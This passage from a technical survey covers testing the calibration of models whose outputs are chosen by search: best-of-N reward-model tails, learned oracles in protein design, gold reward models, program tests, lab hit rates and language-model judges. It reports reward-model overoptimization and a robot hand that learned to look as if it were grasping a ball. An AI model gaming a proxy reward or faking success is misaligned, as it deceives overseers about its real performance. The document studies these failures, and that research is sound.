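To test whether the statistic predicts harm, Gui and colleagues split the questions for each pair in half, using one half to compute the statistic and choose a limit on N, and the other to check whether the limit improved accuracy. It clearly did in 9 of 130 cases. The statistic separated these cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen case where the limit clearly helped had a worse tail than a randomly chosen case from the rest 98.3% of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the 95% interval for the difference, −0.003 to 0.042, includes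 zero.

The experiment therefore does not show that the tail statistic is the better predictor. Four of the six reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so an ordinary test would already have caught them. None of the real pairs resembled the simulation in which a reward model had 83% rank accuracy but a harmful tail. The statistic does add information about which values of N are risky. On the six pairs, limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over always drawing 32 answers. A selection rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked answers did equally well.

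The result for a reward model also depends on which model writes the answers. On code, the tail statistic for Eurus was +0.130 with answers from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 with answers from Claude 3 Haiku.

Changing the reward model's input can have a similar effect. Gui and colleagues also drew 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When four reward models scored the question and answer together, none showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy as N grew. When the Tulu reward model scored the answers alone, its best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points between N = 4 and N = 256. The decline largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual conversation format stayed in place, so losing the format may have mattered more than losing the question.

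### What a finite pool can certify

Testing every N up to 32 does not show what happens at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues proved a bound for two reward models whose quality curves are identical except in the top share δ of the ranking. If quality runs from 0 to 1, their best-of-N results differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N.

A fault that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 answers can change the result by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 10 points at N = 1,000 and 63 points at N = 10,000. For any pool size and any margin of error, there is a reward model that matches the observed results within that margin up to that size, then loses its advantage over random choice at larger sizes. A test can't rule this out, however large its pool of answers or however many questions it includes.

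In the simulations, for example, results with Student-t errors (30 degrees of freedom) were still improving at N = 512, although the theory shows that they must eventually return to the average. A tester who saw only these results would have no reason to expect a decline.

### How many tail labels a check needs

Gui and colleagues do not state how many labels are needed, but their results allow an estimate. Their main test had about 512 questions per task, so labeling the four top-ranked answers to each question took about 2,000 labels for each pair. In the mathematics experiment, the top 1% was two or three answers per problem, or about 1,300 labels across 500 problems. The 95% intervals for the difference between the top 1%'s accuracy and the average accuracy were about ±0.018. If the variation between problems is similar elsewhere, 125 problems would give about ±0.036, and ±0.01 would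 take about 1,600 problems. By this standard, Eurus's tail statistic of −0.014 is not clearly below zero, and it became slightly positive when they used the top eight answers instead of the top four.

These figures assume that the tester also knows the average accuracy for each problem, which Gui and colleagues computed from all 256 answers. This is easy when a program can check the answers. When labels are hard to get, the tester can label only the winner and one random answer for each problem. If the two labels differ for 30% of problems, about 230 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 10 percentage points.

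For a given precision, a larger search requires more scoring but no more labels. To check N = 1,000 on 230 questions, the tester has to generate and score 230,000 answers but label only 460 of them. For most systems, scoring costs far less than labelling.

Testing prediction intervals for winners may take even fewer labels when the failure is severe. In the first example, coverage for the best of 1,000 candidates was 33% instead of 95%. A tester could run ten separate searches, measure the ten winners, and reject the intervals if fewer than eight contain the true value. This test would wrongly reject a model with 95% coverage about 1% of the time, and would miss the one with 33% coverage less than 1% of the time. Ruling out rare failures takes more labels. Even if the intervals for 300 winners all contain the true value, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%.

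The winners must come from separate searches, either on different questions or with independently trained models. The ten best candidates from one search may all resemble each other and share the same error, so measuring all ten may provide little more evidence than measuring one. The tester also has to repeat the check after increasing N or changing the model that generates the candidates, since either change can affect which kinds of candidates rank highest.

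## What can stand in for missing ground truth

If the winners of a search are computer programs, a tester can easily label them by running them. If they are proteins, a laboratory has to make and measure them, and if they are essays, people may disagree about whether they are good. Researchers therefore often grade winners with a substitute for the true outcome. The substitute has its own errors, which can make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

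### Learned oracles

People who design proteins and DNA by computer often score new sequences with a learned oracle, a model trained on existing measurements, instead of testing them in the laboratory. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores give consistent results. They trained 12 design methods eight times each and drew 128 sequences from every run. They then scored the sequences with an oracle and ranked the methods by each run's highest score, averaged over the eight runs.

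One task was to design brighter variants of a green fluorescent protein, using data on 51,715 sequences. Surana and colleagues trained one type of oracle five times, changing only the random seed, and also tried two oracles with different architectures, TAPE and ESM-1b. The table shows the ranks of five of the methods. The last column gives the share of each method's sequences that looked biologically plausible, meaning five properties, such as molecular weight, all fell within the central 99% of the values in the data.

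| Design method | Rank with five copies of one oracle | Rank with TAPE | Rank with ESM-1b | Plausible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 | over 85% |
| MINs | 3, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 8 | over 85% |
| CbAS | 5, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 | over 85% |
| GFN-AL | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5% |
| BO-qEI | 12, 12, 11, 12, 12 | 12 | 2 | 0% |

Three different methods came first across the five seeds. The two methods that scored highest under ESM-1b ranked near the bottom under the other oracles, and almost none of the sequences from these two methods were plausible.

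Agreement between oracles does not show that their scores are right either. In a second task, designing DNA sequences of 50 letters, BootGen ranked first under all five copies of the oracle, but fewer than 30% of its sequences were plausible. Surana and colleagues attribute its lead to errors that the oracle makes outside its training data. The oracle gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences that repeat a single letter, A or T, although the highest score in the data was 0.73. It was trained on about 260,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences.

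More training on the same data is unlikely to fix this. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyses searches that can learn only from a fixed dataset. It relates the unavoidable error to the distance between the data and the best designs, and identifies conditions under which no method can avoid over-optimistic predictions. An oracle that learns from the same dataset faces the same limit.

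A calibration test is especially misleading when the oracle shares errors with the model being tested. In the earlier example of a search over 1,000 candidates, the model's errors had a variance of 1, and its 95% intervals covered the winner's true value only 33% of the time. Suppose flaws in the training data cause half of that variance, and an oracle trained on the same data reproduces the errors from those flaws and makes no others. Measured against this oracle, the intervals would appear to cover the winner's value about 90% of the time.

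Surana and colleagues recommend plausibility checks like those in the table as a supplement to the oracle, and *ProSpero* (2025), a later protein design method, adopts them. The checks catch sequences such as a single repeated letter. They do not show that a plausible sequence works, and they may reject a good design because it is unusual. Pass rates also depend on the reference data. The six methods that did best on the DNA task had much lower pass rates when natural human sequences replaced the task's own dataset as the reference.

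### Landscapes where every answer is known

A laboratory can measure every possible input if there are few enough. The TFBind-8 dataset records how strongly human transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on and off, bind to each of the 4⁸ = 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences. A tester can train a model on some of these sequences, run a search of any strength, and look up the measured value of every sequence it selects.

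Surana and colleagues used TFBind-8 to test the type of oracle that had scored the 50-letter sequences. They trained it on a random 1% of the data and compared its scores with the measurements for the other 99%. The oracle erred most on the strongest and weakest binders. A designer wants to find the strongest binders, but a random 1% sample contains on average fewer than one of the top 65.

The forecaster's dilemma may again explain part of this pattern, since even an ideal model can look worst at the extremes when a tester sorts sequences by true value. Sorting them by predicted score avoids the problem and matches how a search chooses sequences.

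A small landscape also limits how far a search can move from the training data. Two sequences in TFBind-8 can differ in at most eight letters, while the fluorescent protein has 237 positions. Mathematical test functions remove this limit because a formula gives the exact value at any input in any number of dimensions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, list speed and a known optimum among their advantages, but warn that these functions are often too smooth. Changing one amino acid can abruptly alter a real protein's properties. If an uncertainty method fails on a known landscape, that is good evidence against a claim that it works in general, but success shows only that it can work on landscapes of that kind.

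### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how optimizing a language model's answers against a proxy reward model affects their true quality. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. As they optimized answers against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

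For best-of-N selection, they fitted the gold score with the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √( log N − (N − 1)/N ).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They could run such a large test because each label required only computation.

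A gold model also provides an exact probability that one answer is preferred to another, which human labels do not. In this experiment, the training labels always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, even if the two scores were nearly equal. This made the proxies' probabilities miscalibrated, and Gao and colleagues later rescaled them to fit the gold model's probabilities. A tester can use the same setup to check, pair by pair, a proxy's probabilities for answers selected by a search.

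Such a check measures how well the proxy's uncertainty tracks the gold model, not human judgement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a network to capture fully. The two may still share errors. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. Their setup also leaves out mistakes by human labellers, and they cite the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

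### Program tests and proof checkers

In some domains a computer can check whether an answer is right by running a program on test cases, comparing the result of a calculation with a known answer, or verifying each step of a formal proof. *Position*, a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, proposes that any such method should pass tests of this kind before anyone applies it to open-ended text. Exact checkers also make it practical to label every candidate answer, as in the best-of-N tail audit on mathematics problems.

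Program tests are exact only about the cases they include. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 1% of incorrect programs. On an easy problem, where half of the candidates are correct, 99% of the programs that pass are correct. On a hard problem, where one candidate in 1,000 is correct, the share is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

A search that keeps generating programs until one passes the tests will therefore usually return an incorrect program on the hard problem. The same tests can reliably label random programs on ordinary problems but be unreliable for the output of a long search on difficult ones. Manually inspecting a random sample of the programs that passed would reveal this.

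A proof checker such as Lean does not have this weakness, because it verifies the whole argument. But it can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) makes this point about its own theorems. Lean checked the conclusions, but it did not check whether the definitions describe real systems.

Calibration on programs or proofs may also fail to carry over to other subjects. The earlier studies of language models found that confidence predictors trained on factual questions did much worse on mathematics, and there is little reason to expect predictors trained on mathematics to transfer better to factual questions.

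### Laboratory follow-up

Laboratory measurements give real labels at the points a search chose. Reports usually summarize them as a hit rate, the share of tested designs that worked. *ProteoCraft* (2026) gives hit rates for proteins designed to bind to two targets. For the first target, 6 of 35 designs (17%) bound with high affinity. For the second, 4 of 9 (44%) counted as hits under a different definition, and the nine included only designs that cells had successfully produced. If the laboratory had ordered 20 designs to get those nine, the hit rate per design ordered would have been 20%.

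*Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) notes that hit rates also depend on how researchers chose which candidates to test, and that untested candidates do not count as failures. Data from old campaigns is therefore a poor basis for predicting a new hit rate. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) uses one collection of 3,532 tested designs, of which 2,585 come from a single earlier study. In another collection it uses, the designers had chosen what to test using the score under evaluation.

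A hit rate tests calibration only if someone stated probabilities beforehand. Six hits among the 35 designs would match a model that gave each design a probability of 0.17, but would show severe overconfidence in one that gave each 0.8. Protein designers often filter candidates by the confidence scores of structure prediction models, but these are not probabilities of success. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* found that two of the most common scores did not predict experimental outcomes. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, such scores separated successes from failures moderately well, but many failed designs scored better than successful ones. In *ProtDBench* (2026), the share of designs accepted by one structure predictor that actually bound also varied by target, from 30% for one to 62% for another.

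Results from small follow-ups can easily be due to chance. *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* describes a model that predicts whether a plastic will biodegrade. When the researchers made new polymers, the model correctly predicted four of seven within the range where they considered it valid and none of three outside it. If the range made no difference, a split this extreme would still occur one time in six.

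Recording predictions in advance is not difficult. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics experiment run by AI agents. The protocol required the agents to lock their numerical predictions and compute a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, before analysing the withheld measurements. Few published campaigns seem to record probabilities of success in advance.

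#### A registered test on new crystals

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalJev*, used quantum-mechanical calculations in place of laboratory tests. They generated 8,000 new crystal structures and used eight models to estimate the probability that each was stable, meaning that no combination of known competing materials has lower energy. They registered forecasts before running the calculations that would supply the labels.

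One test used a random sample of 1,389 structures, of which 5.8% proved stable. All eight models had overestimated this share, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. Kang and colleagues had also registered corrected forecasts for this sample, based on 595 labels from an earlier random sample of the same structures. These were off by at most 0.9 points, which is within sampling noise. Methods that used no new labels did less well. Importance weighting removed only part of the bias, and a label shift correction made the forecasts too low.

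Another test used the 100 structures that one model ranked highest, as a search would. The model forecast that 99.9 would be stable, and the calculations found 98. That hit rate is high, but failures were about 20 times as frequent as the model forecast. Kang and colleagues explain that a shortlist based on one model's ranking concentrates that model's errors, so the outcomes are not independent.

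The result also depended on which competing materials the researchers counted. In the same calculation with a more complete list, only 52 of the 100 structures remained stable, so the original list had made the test too easy. Laboratory work would also test whether anyone can make the material.

### Language-model judges

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether open-ended answers are correct. *Position* objects that this leaves no firm standard for evaluating uncertainty. Nobody can observe how uncertain a model should have been about an answer, so researchers check whether high uncertainty goes with wrong answers, and the result depends on how they define "wrong".

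A common method counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeds a threshold. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varies only the threshold in an earlier comparison of confidence measures, which had used 0.7, and finds that one measure can rank first or last depending on the threshold. It also gives examples in which two judge models disagree about the same answer, and in which one judge model gives a different verdict when run again.

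Testing calibration does not require a true value for each stated probability, because the test compares stated probabilities with outcomes over many answers. The objection is right that no such value can be observed, and the impossibility result for second-order predictions shows how hard it is to score beliefs about probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual practice for language models as comparing uncertainty with the correctness of the output. *Position* itself calls for uncertainty to track correctness, and recommends breaking long answers into separate factual claims that outside sources can confirm or refute.

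The threshold problem has a similar answer. "Similarity above 0.3" and "similarity above 0.7" are different events, so a calibrated model should usually give them different probabilities. If the tester defines a right answer before the model states its confidence, changing the threshold changes the question. The remaining practical problem is whether the judge applies the definition correctly.

#### How a judge's errors distort the test

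*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error in judging whether an answer is correct. Errors unrelated to a model's uncertainty add noise to a comparison of uncertainty methods without favouring any of them, while errors that correlate with the uncertainty score favour some methods over others. For example, several text-matching measures tend to mark long answers wrong, and some uncertainty scores rise with answer length, so the measure and the score agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under such measures, but it came last when language models judged the answers.

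Even unrelated errors distort calibration error. Liu and colleagues report that automatic grading is sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 15% of answers. The judge will mark

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

of them as right, so a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 12 percentage points. A tester who knows the judge's error rate can undo this by subtracting 0.15 from the observed share and dividing by 0.70.

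After a search, the judge is more likely to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the wrong programs that reward models ranked highest looked polished, and that polish may also lead a judge to accept them. If only 70% of the answers the search selects with a confidence of 0.9 are right, a judge that accepts every right answer and two thirds of the wrong ones will mark 90% as right, and the model will appear perfectly calibrated.

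Mason and Anand prove a limit on judges that see only the text of an answer. If checking a claim takes more resources than the judge has, a true summary of an obscure study and an invented one can look identical, so the judge has to treat them alike. The limit does not apply to a judge with access to the sources or enough time to run the code.

Santilli and colleagues compared automatic graders with human annotations of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with people most closely. They still recommend checking any judge against people before using it on a new task. If the judge will grade answers selected by a search, the check should use such answers too, since a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on those. Liu and colleagues avoid judges by measuring a model's confidence in the options of multiple-choice questions, treating each option as if the model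 had written it. This makes the labels exact, but the options may be answers that the model would never have produced, let alone ones that a search would have selected.

### A procedure for testing what a search selects

Whatever the source of labels, the same steps apply:

1. Define a right answer or a successful design, and decide how to count candidates that fail before anyone can measure them.
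2. Fix the model and the search strength, such as the number of candidates per search. Run many separate searches, and record the model's stated probability for each winner before anyone obtains a label.
3. Label a random sample of the winners with the best source available. If an oracle or a judge supplies the labels, check some of them, also chosen at random, against measurements or people.
4. Compare the outcomes with the stated probabilities.
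5. Increase the search strength and repeat the test with new winners and newly stated probabilities.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 60 winners a probability of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 48 should be right, and 41 or fewer will be right only about 2% of the time. A test that fails the model at 41 or fewer will detect a drop in the true rate to 60% about 93% of the time. Repeating the test at four search strengths raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 9%, so a borderline failure is a reason to collect more labels.

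Step 5 matters because each result applies to only one search strength. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026) tests a model that ranks a panel of possible changes to a protein and estimates the probability that its top-ranked change is the best in the panel. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of that probability from 0.203 to 0.114 on protein families not used for recalibration. A larger panel would be a stronger search, so its top-ranked changes would need their own test.

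If the probabilities fail, the tester can recalibrate them on the new labels, but a very small sample may make them worse. In the crystal study, adjusting the forecasts with 25 random labels made them worse in 58% to 83% of draws. Making only part of the suggested adjustment reduced this to between 20% and 42%, and a few hundred labels worked much better. Labels from the selected candidates are also a poor basis for recalibrating predictions about the rest. When Kang and colleagues simulated searches that recalibrated only on the structures they had selected, the models underestimated the number of stable structures left in the pool by 76% to 80%. Anyone who needs probabilities for the remaining candidates also has to label a random sample of them.
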